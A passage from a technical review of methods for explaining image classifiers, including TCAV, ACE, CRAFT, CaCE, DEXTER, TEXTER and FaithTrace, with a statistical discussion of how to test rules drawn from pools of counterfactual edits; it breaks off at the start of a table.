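The TCAV paper also describes a test with a partly known answer. The researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom, and varied how often the word was the right one. A network that relies on the words should do badly on pictures without them. By this measure, all four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers their reliance on it depended on how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores followed both patterns. Fifty people looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and judged whether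 the picture or the caption was more important. They were right only 52 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

### Concepts that nobody chose in advance

With TCAV, someone has to think of a concept such as "striped" before testing it. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues automated this step in ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations). This ACE is unrelated to the counterfactual method of the same name that GIFT uses for faces. It cuts photographs of one class into patches at several scales, enlarges each patch to the size of a full picture and runs it through the network. It then groups patches with similar activations and discards outliers. One group might contain wheels and another road. Each group serves as the example set for a concept vector, and ACE ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores.

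CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the grouping with a factorisation. The activations of all the patches form a table A with one row per patch, and CRAFT looks for two smaller tables that approximately reproduce it:

A ≈ U · W, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each row of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one patch. Suppose W contains the concepts (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A patch with activations (4, 2, 0) contains 2 units of the first and none of the second, while a patch with activations (2, 4, 9) contains 1 unit of the first and 3 of the second. A patch can therefore belong to several concepts at once, which ACE's groups do not allow. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the patches where that concept is strong and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer.

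CRAFT ranks the concepts by randomly reducing their amounts, running the rest of the network and measuring how much of the variation in the class score each concept accounts for. It therefore intervenes on activations rather than on images.

Neither method names its concepts. A person has to look at the patches and decide what they share, much as someone has to interpret the coordinates in StylEx or the unnamed directions in DiDAE's dictionary. Patches are also poorly suited to showing properties of a whole scene, such as one vehicle being to the left of another.

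### When a concept accompanies a cause

In street photographs, cars and bicycles often appear together. A bicycle classifier may ignore cars, but a method that looks for associations could still report "car" as a reason for its decisions. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, raised this objection to TCAV and tested TCAV against interventions on the same classifiers.

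Their simplest pictures contain a single bar. Its orientation, horizontal or vertical, is the class, and its colour, red or green, is the concept. Because they drew the bars themselves, they could recolour one without changing anything else and so measure the true effect of colour. In one training set, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical ones green. The network still learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

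They then trained networks on four other mixtures. The last two columns give estimates from a variational autoencoder, which either generated both versions of a bar from scratch or edited an existing picture.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | TCAV | Both versions drawn | Existing picture edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
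| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

Even a mild imbalance of 60 to 40 gave an irrelevant colour a TCAV score of 0.76. Similarly, when Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object onto 60 per cent of bathroom photographs and 40 per cent of shower photographs, the object's TCAV score was 0.72, although its true effect on the classifier was 0.13.

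Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation in the data caused TCAV's error, and a small example shows how it could. Suppose a layer has one neuron for greenness and another for verticality, and the classifier uses only verticality, so its gradient for "vertical" is (0, 1) on every image. If most of the green examples are vertical, the vector for "green" may include a small verticality component and come out as (0.98, 0.20). The directional derivative is then 0.20 for every vertical bar. Since all of these derivatives are positive, the TCAV score is 1.0, although the classifier does not respond to green. The significance test does not detect the error, because the small verticality component appears in every run.

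Choosing green examples of both orientations would remove the tilt. This is easy with bars, but with photographs the analyst would have to know which other properties tend to accompany the concept, and pictures of the concept without those properties may be hard to find.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV. TCAV's neutral value is 0.5 and CaCE's is 0, and a TCAV score of 0.76 means that a concept helps in 76 per cent of images, not that its effect is 0.76. Goyal and colleagues also do not mention TCAV's significance test. TCAV put the four mixtures in nearly the right order, but this is little evidence that it detects causes, because the plain difference in the network's average output between red and green bars did the same without any intervention. TCAV's score of 1.0 for the irrelevant colour is still a serious failure on any scale.

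The autoencoder's results are equally relevant to pooled counterfactuals. Drawing both versions of a bar from scratch gave estimates within 0.05 of the true effect in every row. Editing an existing picture, which is closer to what most counterfactual systems do, gave an estimate of 0.04 for a true effect of 0.39. An intervention made through a generator can therefore miss most of an effect, whereas TCAV's estimate was too high.

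Generators also learn from correlated data, and Goyal and colleagues warn that one might add cars whenever it is used to add bicycles. They propose checking two things: changing the class itself should strongly affect the classifier, and changing an invented concept with no link to the class should not affect it. On coloured digits, the first change had an average effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and the second had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check would be a clear warning, but a generator can pass both and still distort the concept of interest.

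### DEXTER: a written report for each class

Several recent systems explain classifiers in words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a global method that writes a report on each class and needs only the classifier, with no photographs. The method searches for a prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures the classifier assigns to the class with high confidence.

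The prompt is a sentence with some blanks. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes it, and Stable Diffusion turns the result into a picture. The loss for a class is −log n, where n is the probability that the classifier gives to that class. Training changes only a short string of numbers placed in front of the sentence, which steers BERT's choice of words.

Carnemolla and colleagues found that the signal from the classifier was too weak to be useful after passing back through the whole image generator. They therefore gave each blank a provisional target word and added a second loss that rewards BERT for choosing it. Another word replaces the target only if its average loss over all its appearances is lower than the target's. Suppose the target has a loss of 0.5, and another word has scored 0.9, 1.0 and then, by luck, 0.2. The target stays because the other word's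 average loss is 0.7.

DEXTER keeps the pictures that the classifier assigns to the class, captions them and asks a vision-language model to explain the classifier's reasoning and possible biases from the captions. This resembles the pooling stage of GIFT, except that DEXTER's captions describe single pictures that all have the same label. If the prompt contains "snowplough", the image generator will probably add snow, and every caption may mention it whether or not the classifier relies on it. This is the same problem as with the cars and bicycles, but here the correlation comes from the image generator's training data.

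In one test, 100 people compared pictures from DEXTER and an earlier system, DiffExplainer, with heat maps of the image regions that influenced a classifier. They chose DEXTER more often for similarity in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer for similarity in shape, texture or colour. They answered "none" less often for DEXTER. This is modest evidence that DEXTER's pictures contain relevant things, but the test didn't cover the sentences in DEXTER's report.

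Carnemolla and colleagues also tested DEXTER on collections of faces and on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background, land or water, tends to match the bird's species. They say that DEXTER outperforms existing methods at explaining models globally and reporting biases. Datasets with a planted link, like Waterbirds, are the better test because they contain a known bias for the method to find.

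### TEXTER: words for one prediction

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) presents TEXTER, a local method that explains single predictions. TEXTER selects its wording from about 130 short phrases. A language model given only the class name writes 100 of them, and a model also given the photograph writes 30.

CLIP links the phrases to the classifier. It represents pictures and texts in one shared space, and a linear map trained on unlabelled photographs converts the classifier's activations into that space. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, picks the phrases closest to the photograph's converted activations. For a cat on a sofa, it picked "cushions". TEXTER first identifies the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction, then generates a picture that activates them strongly and compares the phrases with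 that picture. For the cat, it picked "whisker spots". With transformers, this works only if a sparse autoencoder first separates the mixed activations into simpler units. A vision transformer gave the original label to 99 per cent of the generated pictures when an autoencoder was used, compared with 11 per cent without one.

Those figures show that the generated pictures keep something the classifier responds to, though the classifier would also respond to an adversarial pattern. The main test of the phrases is weaker because it measures how well they match TEXTER's own generated pictures, which is close to how TEXTER selected them. When Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases with the original photographs instead, Text-To-Concept did better than TEXTER on all five classifiers. They expected this because Text-To-Concept's phrases are supposed to describe the photograph.

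A more independent test uses a separate model to find the region that each phrase refers to, then adds those regions to a blank picture or deletes them from the original. TEXTER's regions affected all five classifiers more than Text-To-Concept's did. The gap was small for the common network ResNet-50, where adding the regions scored 0.490 for TEXTER, 0.481 for Text-To-Concept and 0.482 for phrases picked at random. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that "cat body" and "striped pattern" cover nearly the same pixels, so the test can't show which phrase is right.

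### FaithTrace: TCAV's derivative with a text

FaithTrace, also a local method, comes from the same group. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, rank the phrases by their effect on the class score instead of their similarity to a picture. For a phrase t, they find the direction in the classifier's activations that would bring the photograph closer to t in CLIP's space:

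v_t = ∂s(h(z), t) / ∂z

Here z is the activations, h is the linear map into CLIP's space, and s is the similarity between the picture and the phrase. The vector v_t, scaled to length 1, serves as TCAV's concept vector, and the phrase's score is the directional derivative of the class score along it. Because the phrase replaces TCAV's example pictures, users don't have to collect, for example, thirty photographs of arms.

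| ResNet-50, best phrase per image | Average derivative | Share of negative derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% |
| Random phrase | −0.041 | 85.5% |

No other method can beat FaithTrace on this test, because FaithTrace picks the phrase with the largest derivative from the list they all use, and the test measures that derivative. FaithTrace also leads on a second test, which takes larger steps, up to 32 per cent of the length of the activation vector, and tracks the classifier's confidence. This is somewhat stronger evidence, because the trend over a small step may not continue over a large one. But both tests use the same direction for each phrase, so if the direction for "orange plumage" represents something other than orange plumage, neither test will detect the error.

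The results for the random phrases give some reason to suspect such errors. Language models wrote all the phrases to fit the class, but 85.5 per cent of the random picks would lower the class's score. It seems unlikely that most sensible descriptions of a class count against it, so many of the directions probably contain much besides the meaning of the phrase. Yamauchi and colleagues did generate pictures from some of the shifted activations, and "perched on rock" produced rock-like textures, but they show only a few examples.

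FaithTrace's most useful output may be a hypothesis for someone else to test. ResNet-50 and four other classifiers sometimes mislabel birds, and in one case a jay was labeled a "little blue heron". FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat" as the explanation, and most training photographs of that heron do show wetlands. Replacing the wetland with a garden in a few hundred photographs would show whether the wetland causes such errors. Counting the phrases over many images could also turn these local explanations into a global ranking, much as SECA does with people's notes.

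*Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, by Sammani and Deligiannis, connects words and activations in the opposite direction, by training a small network to map text into the classifier's feature space. Sammani and Deligiannis object to explanation systems trained on human-written reasons because these systems learn to say what annotators want to hear.

### Which kind of explanation is faithful?

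An explanation is faithful if it describes what drives the classifier's decisions. GIFT starts from counterfactuals that Zablocki and colleagues call faithful. Their table of explanation families gives that label to counterfactuals but not to concept-based methods.

There is a good argument for the distinction. A counterfactual records two pictures that the classifier actually labelled differently. A TCAV score depends on the example pictures someone chose, and it describes a tiny step in activation space that may not match any change in a real picture. The bars show how badly a TCAV score can go wrong even with a simple network and a colour as the concept.

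But the label applies to the pair of pictures, while a reader of GIFT's output gets a sentence. A generator, a captioner and a language model come between the two, and any of them can introduce an error. Concept methods read the classifier's own activations, usually on real photographs, and have fewer steps that can introduce errors before a person names the result. CRAFT also changes the activations and observes the output, so calling the whole family "not faithful" is too sweeping. The newer text methods lose part of this advantage because they depend on CLIP and on phrases written by language models.

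GIFT differs most clearly from TCAV in its last stage, which edits new images and measures the effect. Zablocki and colleagues call their approach "causally grounded" in their 2026 abstract, and this stage is the best reason to agree. But the same test would work equally well on a hypothesis from TCAV, a group of patches from ACE or a phrase from FaithTrace. Rules drawn from counterfactuals can be false too, so they need the test as much as rules drawn from concept vectors.

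Goyal and colleagues partly compared the two approaches on the same classifiers. They tested concept vectors against interventions on a concept they had already named, but didn't test the search for counterfactuals, the captions or the pooling, which are the steps where a system like GIFT is most likely to fail. The tests of TEXTER and FaithTrace compare them only with random phrases and other methods that match text to activations.

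A fuller comparison could use GIFT's own classifiers. TCAV could score the same lists of hypotheses for the twelve CLEVR classifiers, and its scores could be checked against the known rules. The driving classifier with the planted bias would be a harder test. Busy streets tend to have traffic in every lane, so a concept vector for "vehicle in the left lane" would easily end up representing traffic in general.

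## What a pool of counterfactuals can support

The final output of most of the systems described so far is a number, such as the share of captions that mention a feature or the share of images whose label an edit changes. These numbers are estimates from samples of images, and some estimate something other than what a reader would expect.

### Frequency and reliance

The simplest result of pooling is the frequency of each change. If 60 of 100 edits that turn "young" into "old" add wrinkles, wrinkles have a frequency of 60 per cent. This differs from the classifier's reliance on wrinkles, which is how often the label would change if someone added or removed only wrinkles. CaCE and PNS are attempts to measure reliance. Frequency can be a poor guide to it because most searches look for the smallest edit that flips the label, which favours features that take only a small edit to change, as well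 as features with a large effect on the classifier.

A hypothetical driving classifier shows how misleading this can be. It gives each photograph a score:

score = 2 · (vehicle in the left lane) + 2 · (wet road) − 1

Each bracket is 1 if the photograph has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A positive score means "cannot turn right". In 100 photographs with an empty left lane and a dry road, the score is −1, and adding either a vehicle in that lane or a wet road raises it to +1. Suppose painting in a vehicle changes 4 per cent of the pixels and wetting the road changes 30 per cent.

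| | Vehicle in the left lane | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the score | 2 | 2 |
| Labels that flip if someone adds it | 100 | 100 |
| Pixels changed | 4% | 30% |
| Smallest edits that add it | 100 | 0 |

Anyone who counted the edits would conclude that the classifier ignores wet roads, and a thousand more photographs of the same kind would only make that conclusion look more certain. Photographs that start with both features would help. They score 3, and removing one feature still leaves a score of 1, so the smallest edit that flips the label removes both. If the pool had equal numbers of both kinds, the vehicle would appear in every edit and the wet road in half of them.

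Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, looked for this bias in pictures of a square on a plain background. Their classifier relied mainly on the background, which covers many more pixels than the square. They measured how often the flips changed the background, relative to how often the background outweighed the square in the classifier's decisions. This ratio was 37 per cent for ACE, 7 per cent for a faster version of DiME, and zero for DiME itself, so a pool of DiME's edits would have left out the feature the classifier relied on most.

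The ease of changing some features may not fully explain the bias. Only 28 per cent of DiME's flips on the squares also flipped a second network trained to imitate the classifier, so many of the others may have been adversarial patterns. The bias also depends on the task. On portraits with a copyright tag, every method scored between 70 and 100 per cent.

Wachter and colleagues had already suggested giving people several different counterfactuals for one decision. Bender and colleagues make the counterfactuals differ by using a lock, which stops the search for a second one from repeating the changes in the first. With the vehicle locked, the search in the driving example would have to make the road wet. Locking gives a better list of candidate features, but counting them still wouldn't measure how much the classifier relies on each.

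### Who sets the price of an edit

The distance measure determines the size of an edit, independently of the classifier. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists among those assumptions that the training data alone can put different features on a common scale. In the law-school example, a pool of edits for the same network would have pointed to grades under one distance measure and to the exam under the other.

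Different algorithms add to the disagreement. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the widely varying counterfactuals that ten algorithms gave for one rejected credit applicant. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that even a single method can return several valid counterfactuals for the same case, which lets whoever publishes the explanation choose a convenient one. Pooling makes it harder to pick a single flattering edit, but the choice of algorithm still affects every edit in the pool.

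SHAP, another measure of importance, divides a prediction's score among the input features, but *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) shows that features with zero or negative SHAP weights can still help cause a decision. A claim that a feature "matters" therefore needs to specify whether it refers to the feature's share of the score, its frequency among edits or the effect of changing it.

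### The edits that failed

A pool normally contains only edits that flipped the label. In tests by Bender and colleagues, the success rate ranged from 3.4 per cent, for ACE on the squares, to 100 per cent. Discarding failed edits distorts the counts if some features are harder to edit than others.

Suppose a classifier's decision depends on glasses in 100 portraits and on the hairline in another 100. The generator flips the label in 90 of the first group and 30 of the second. Glasses then account for 90 of the 120 successful edits, or 75 per cent, although the decision depends on them in only half of the portraits.

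If the researchers report how many edits failed, a reader can calculate how much the failures could change a feature's share. Suppose a feature appears in 60 per cent of the successful edits. ACE flipped 99 per cent of the labels on one smile classifier, so the feature's share over all the portraits would be between 59 and 60 per cent, depending on what the failed edits might have contained. On a blond-hair classifier, ACE flipped only 51 per cent, so the range would be 31 to 80 per cent.

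Screening for image quality has a similar effect. The skin-cancer audit kept an image only if its edits looked acceptable for all five classifiers, so its percentages describe lesions that all the generators could edit well.

### How precise a count is

Even an unbiased count varies with the choice of images. If 20 of 100 captions mention a feature, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its frequency runs from about 13 to 29 per cent. The calculation uses Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n is the number of captions and z is 1.96:

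( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The interval is 8 to 42 per cent for 4 mentions in 20 captions, and 18 to 23 per cent for 200 in 1,000. Halving its width takes roughly four times as many images, so 100 captions give little support for ranking a feature with 24 mentions above one with 20.

The formula assumes the images are independent. If several street photographs come from the same drive, they share a road and the weather, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

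The images must also represent the population the rule describes. GIFT tests its hypotheses on equal numbers of images from each class. Suppose an edit changes the label of 60 out of 100 images labelled "cannot turn right" and 10 out of 100 labelled "can turn right", or 35 per cent overall. If 90 per cent of photographs from real roads are labelled "can turn right", the edit would change the label of 15 per cent of photographs from real roads.

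### Two rules with almost the same score

For GIFT's vision transformer trained on metal objects, the true rule had a CaCE of 37.4 per cent and "red metal object" had 36.4 per cent. The scores Zablocki and colleagues report for this classifier are consistent with a total of 198 images. Editing metal objects changed the label as predicted in 74 images and never in the opposite direction. Editing red metal objects changed it as predicted in 73 images and in the opposite direction in one.

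Both rules were tested on the same images, so the right comparison is a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the images where the label followed one rule but not the other. If the rules were equally good, each of these images would be equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

The same difference in the number of images two rules succeed on can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the rules disagree. If one rule succeeds on ten images where the other fails, and the reverse never happens, the p-value is 0.002. If the disagreements split 55 to 45, the difference is still ten images, but the p-value is 0.37.

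GIFT reports only the totals, so the number of disagreements is unknown. This doesn't matter for the two metal rules. Their totals, 74 and 73, differ by one, so the disagreements must split as evenly as an odd number can, which gives a p-value of 1. For one classifier of purple objects, "purple object" succeeded on 139 images and "purple cylinder" on 105. Even with as many disagreements as these totals allow, the split would be 93 to 59 and the p-value about 0.007. The interventions therefore support the true rule, "purple object", over "purple cylinder", but they can't separate the two metal rules.

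Directed information, the correlation that GIFT uses as a filter, did separate the metal rules. It was 83.4 per cent for metal and 14.7 per cent for red metal. Red metal matches the label poorly because many scenes get the label for metal without containing any red metal objects.

A more direct test is an edit for which the rules predict different results. Adding a green metal object to a scene without metal should flip the label if the rule is "metal object" and leave it unchanged if the rule is "red metal object". Zablocki and colleagues tested "green metal object" as a separate hypothesis and found a CaCE of 29.3 per cent, or 58 images. This is much stronger evidence against the red rule than the difference of one percentage point.

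### Twenty-seven candidates for one classifier

Testing many features makes it likely that some will pass by luck. If 27 irrelevant features each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 75 per cent. The problem is worse for methods that search large dictionaries. If 6,144 irrelevant directions, the size of the dictionary in DiDAE's freight-car example, were tested at the 5 per cent level, about 300 would pass. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians should develop multiple-testing methods for the related task of checking proposed circuits inside a network when researchers screen thousands of neurons.

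GIFT proposed 27 features for the "old" classifier and tested six of them by editing faces. Zablocki and colleagues don't report significance tests, but their scores are enough to run a simple one. For each feature, the table shows how many faces changed label as predicted and how many changed in the opposite direction. If a feature has no consistent effect, the two numbers should be about equal.

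| Feature | As predicted | Opposite | p-value | Holm's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 32 | 9 | 0.0004 | 0.0019 |
| Wrinkles on forehead | 14 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0019 |
| Wrinkles around eyes | 14 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0020 |
| Neck wrinkles | 7 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.0021 |
| Drooping eyelids | 8 | 3 | 0.23 | not reached |
| Receding hairline | 10 | 6 | 0.45 | not reached |

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5 per cent, even when the tests share images. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 27 candidates, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/27, the next no more than 0.05/26, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value over its limit, and that feature and all later ones fail. The 27 candidates include 21 that were not tested, which are treated as failures. Glasses and both kinds of facial wrinkles still pass.

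A correction for multiple tests doesn't remove the bias in the highest score. If six features each changed the label in 5 per cent of faces, the highest of their six scores would average about 7 per cent in samples of 200 faces. Selecting the top feature and reporting its score from the same images will tend to exaggerate its effect.

### Choosing and testing on the same images

The feature combinations add a second round of selection. Zablocki and colleagues built them from the four features with a PNS of at least 5 per cent. The receding hairline only just qualified, although its p-value of 0.45 gives little reason to think it has a consistent effect. Four features allow eleven combinations, of which the results include six.

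Zablocki and colleagues describe a single set of 200 test images and mention no separate set for the combinations, so they apparently tested the combinations on some or all of the same faces. If so, a chance flip can count twice. Suppose a badly painted hairline happens to make one face look older to the classifier. That flip helps the hairline reach the 5 per cent cut-off, and the same face may flip again when the editor adds both the hairline and glasses.

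The remedy is to choose the features and combinations on one set of images, write the list down, and then measure the effects on held-out images. Splitting 200 faces in half would make the confidence intervals about 1.4 times as wide, so drawing new images is better where possible. CelebA contains around 200,000 faces, and editing them takes most of the effort.

Holding out images doesn't protect against an error that also affects the held-out images. An editor that lightens the skin whenever it adds glasses will do so in those faces too.

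### Correcting for failed edits and wrong captions

If the editor's success rate is known, researchers can correct a score for failed edits. With a true effect of 60 per cent and an editor that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the measured effect is 42 per cent if failed edits leave the label alone. More generally,

measured effect = s · e + (1 − s) · r

where s is the editor's success rate, e is the true effect and r is the share of failed edits that change the label anyway.

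Dividing 42 by 0.7 recovers the true effect when r is zero. But the success rate is an estimate too. If 35 of 50 inspected edits worked, the confidence interval for the success rate is 56 to 81 per cent. The corrected effect could then be anywhere from 52 to 75 per cent, before allowing for sampling error in the 42. The correction also assumes that edits succeed equally often whether or not the feature matters in an image. An editor that works best in simple scenes may violate this assumption.

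Unequal success rates can reverse a ranking of features. If a feature has a true effect of 50 per cent and its edits succeed 95 per cent of the time, it will score 47.5 per cent. It will then rank above a feature with a larger true effect whose edits fail often enough to bring its score below 47.5 per cent. Checking the edits for each feature is therefore more important than finding one average success rate.

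Captions need a similar correction. Suppose a captioner mentions a feature in 90 per cent of the pairs where it changed and in 5 per cent of the pairs where it didn't. If 20 per cent of all captions mention the feature, it changed in (20 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 18 per cent, of pairs. A feature that never changed would still appear in about five of every 100 captions, which might be enough for a language model to include it in its list.

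Controls can show how often a system finds patterns that aren't there. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) ran its method on a random classifier. As expected, the method produced no valid counterfactuals, but its edits still changed the answer of a separate judge classifier for almost 20 per cent of the images. Edits can therefore contain recurring changes that are unrelated to the target classifier.

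Other interpretability methods carry the same risk. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard analyses of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper warns that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it argues for testing each finding against an explicit alternative.

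### Variation between runs of the language model

A language model can return different lists of hypotheses from the same captions, because it usually samples words partly at random. The order of the captions may also affect the list. Zablocki and colleagues report one list for each classifier, so their results don't show how much the lists vary between runs.

The main result for CLEVR is uncertain even without this problem. The list contained the true rule for 11 of 12 classifiers, which gives a confidence interval of 65 to 99 per cent for the success rate on similar classifiers. The interval should probably be wider, because the 12 classifiers share six rules between them.

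Repeating the pooling step takes little compute compared with making new counterfactuals. If the true rule appears in 6 of 10 runs, the interval for its chance of appearing is 31 to 83 per cent. The combined list from five independent runs would include the rule about 99 per cent of the time if that chance is 60 per cent. But the combined list will also contain more false hypotheses, and Holm's limits will be stricter.

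Repeated runs on one set of captions measure only the variation due to the language model. Drawing a new random sample of captions for each run adds the variation due to sampling. Researchers have to regenerate the counterfactuals to include the randomness of the search as well.

### Whether the same edits would come back

The search can be sensitive to details that nobody would notice. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) defines this sensitivity as local instability. In simplified notation, it is

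instability(x) = E[ d( CF(x), CF(x̃) ) ]

where x̃ is a slightly altered copy of the input x, CF gives the counterfactual for each, d measures the distance between the two counterfactuals, and E is the average over many such copies. A value near zero means that almost identical inputs receive almost identical counterfactuals.

The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that counterfactuals close to real data tend to be more stable, which favours using a good generator. It also describes how researchers deliberately trained models so that small changes to an input drastically altered the size of the recommended change for some groups of people. A large pool might not expose this, because the manipulation could affect every image from a group.

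Retraining the classifier can also make counterfactuals fail. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black (2021) found that this often happens after retraining from different starting weights or without one training example. Making the edit larger did not reliably prevent it. Whether a counterfactual still worked depended more on how confident the network was about the edited input and how smoothly its output varied nearby.

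A classifier's accuracy does not predict its counterfactual behaviour. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) compared models with similar accuracy and found that they differed substantially in whether nearby counterfactuals existed and how far away they were. Replacing only the classifier head, the last part of the network, changed the results. A global rule should therefore name the exact version of the classifier it describes.

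Unstable edits don't always make a pool unstable. If the search switches at random between two equally good edits, their frequencies can settle down over many images. DeGrave and colleagues found the same key attributes after retraining some of their generators, which gives some support to the attributes they reported. But pooling may not remove the instability. Sobieski and Biecek's directions had almost the same flip rate when they came from different source photographs, but they changed different parts of the face.

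### A protocol for testing a pooled rule

The following protocol is a synthesis of these remedies and standard statistics, not a published method.

1. Define the population and the classifier version. Draw images at random, with both labels represented, and set some aside for testing. Keep photographs from the same person or drive in the same set.
2. Make at least two counterfactuals per image, using a lock or a second distance measure. Record every failed attempt and its starting label.
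3. Run the same procedure on a classifier with random weights. Where it produces no flips, caption the edits anyway to find changes that the generator makes regardless of the classifier.
4. Run the language model several times on different random selections of captions. Combine the lists, add any combinations of features worth testing, and fix the final list before looking at the test images.
5. Add or remove each feature in the test images. Have people who don't know the classifier's answers check whether the edit worked. Repaint a similar area without changing the feature, as a control for side effects.
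6. Report additions and removals separately, with confidence intervals, editing success rates and the scores before and after correction. Apply Holm's correction to the whole list.
7. If two rules score alike, edit new images for which they predict different labels and compare the rules with a paired test.
8. Make some of the counterfactuals again with different random seeds and check whether the same features lead the list. Retrain the classifier as well if the rule is supposed to apply to later versions.

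The editing in step 5 is likely to be a large part of the work. A margin of error of five percentage points can require 385 images per feature, so ten features would need 3,850 edits and as many control edits. A smaller audit could test fewer features, but it should keep the held-out images and the controls. Holm's correction requires no extra edits, and researchers can apply it to results they have already published.

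## Which images and features the pool misses

A pool of counterfactual edits may miss some features that the classifier responds to, and its rules may leave many of the classifier's decisions unexplained. Held-out images and corrected p-values can't reveal these gaps, because they test only whether the rules already on the list are sound.

### How rare a feature can be

Suppose a feature is decisive in a share p of images, meaning that the counterfactuals for those images change it. A random image has a chance of 1 − p of not being one of them, and for N independent images the chances multiply. The probability that the feature never appears in the pool is therefore

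(1 − p)^N

If each edit independently has probability p of showing a feature, the chance that a pool of N edits misses it is (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 per cent, a pool of 100 edits has a 37 per cent chance of missing the feature. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for N gives the number of edits needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the feature at least once.

| Share of images in which the feature is decisive | Chance that 20 edits miss it | Chance that 100 edits miss it | Edits for a 95% chance of seeing it |
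|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 149 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | 29 |

Zablocki and colleagues needed only 20 pairs to find the left-lane bias in the driving classifier. That is plausible for a planted bias, which affects a large share of the images. But 20 pairs would be weak evidence that the classifier has no other bias.

A feature may need to appear more than once, because GIFT's pooling step prompts the language model for factors that recur. If the model lists only features that appear in at least three captions, a feature with a p of 1 per cent has only an 8 per cent chance of being listed from 100 pairs. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 630 pairs.

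### What gets lost on the way to the list

These figures hold only if the generator can draw every decisive change and the captioner describes it. If the generator succeeds in a share g of the relevant images, and the captioner describes a share c of the resulting changes, the feature appears in only p · g · c of the captions. For example, if a feature is decisive in 5 per cent of images, the generator draws it half the time and the captioner describes 60 per cent of those changes, it appears in 1.5 per cent of the captions. The chance that 100 edits miss it then rises from 0.6 to 22 per cent. If g or c is zero, the feature never appears in the captions, however many edits are made.

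Some generators rarely change the features that matter most to the classifier. In tests by Bender and colleagues on tissue images from several hospitals, ACE's edits changed the classifier's dominant feature at 13 per cent of the expected rate, and DiME's did so at 2 per cent.

The CLEVR captioner doesn't describe changes of shape or size (c = 0), so Zablocki and colleagues left rules about them out of their test. GIFT's 11 successes out of 12 therefore apply only to rules that its captioner can express. If the classifier had detected spheres, the edits might have turned spheres into cubes without the change appearing in any caption.

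The correlation filter then removes features from the list. For the "old" classifier, it removed 21, including grey hair, which scored 12.3 per cent against a threshold of 15. Long and voluminous hair narrowly missed the threshold with 14.9 per cent, and tired-looking eyes scored 13.4. With 200 images, a different answer about a single face can move the score by around 0.7 points, so the scores are much less precise than the cut-off.

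Some of these losses can be detected. If a label flipped but the caption mentions nothing on the final list, either the caption is wrong or the list is incomplete. Counting such pairs takes almost no effort.

### Edits that matter to people but not to the classifier

A classifier may also rely on features that have no everyday name. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, investigated this by allowing only edits that people can name. One of their tasks is to decide from a street photograph whether a car should stop or move. The system works in three steps:

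1. Take a photograph labelled "stop" and find the photograph labelled "move" whose objects are most similar, using people's annotations of both.
2. Calculate the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the first list of objects into the second. The cost depends on distances in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, so replacing a car with a bus is cheaper than replacing it with a tree.
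3. Have a diffusion model make these edits one at a time, until the classifier's label flips or no edits remain.

If the classifier's labels depended only on the listed objects, and the editor worked perfectly, making every edit would always flip the label, because the final picture would contain the same objects as a photograph that the classifier had labelled "move". But with DenseNet, a common convolutional network, 11 to 15 per cent of the labels never flipped, depending on the order of the edits.

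Volunteers then marked the step in some of these sequences where they thought the label should change. The table gives results for five of the eight classifiers. Two of the five are Claude models, general-purpose systems that Spanos and colleagues prompted to classify the photographs.

| Classifier | Edits until its label flipped | Edits until people would change it | Images without visible errors |
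|---|---|---|---|
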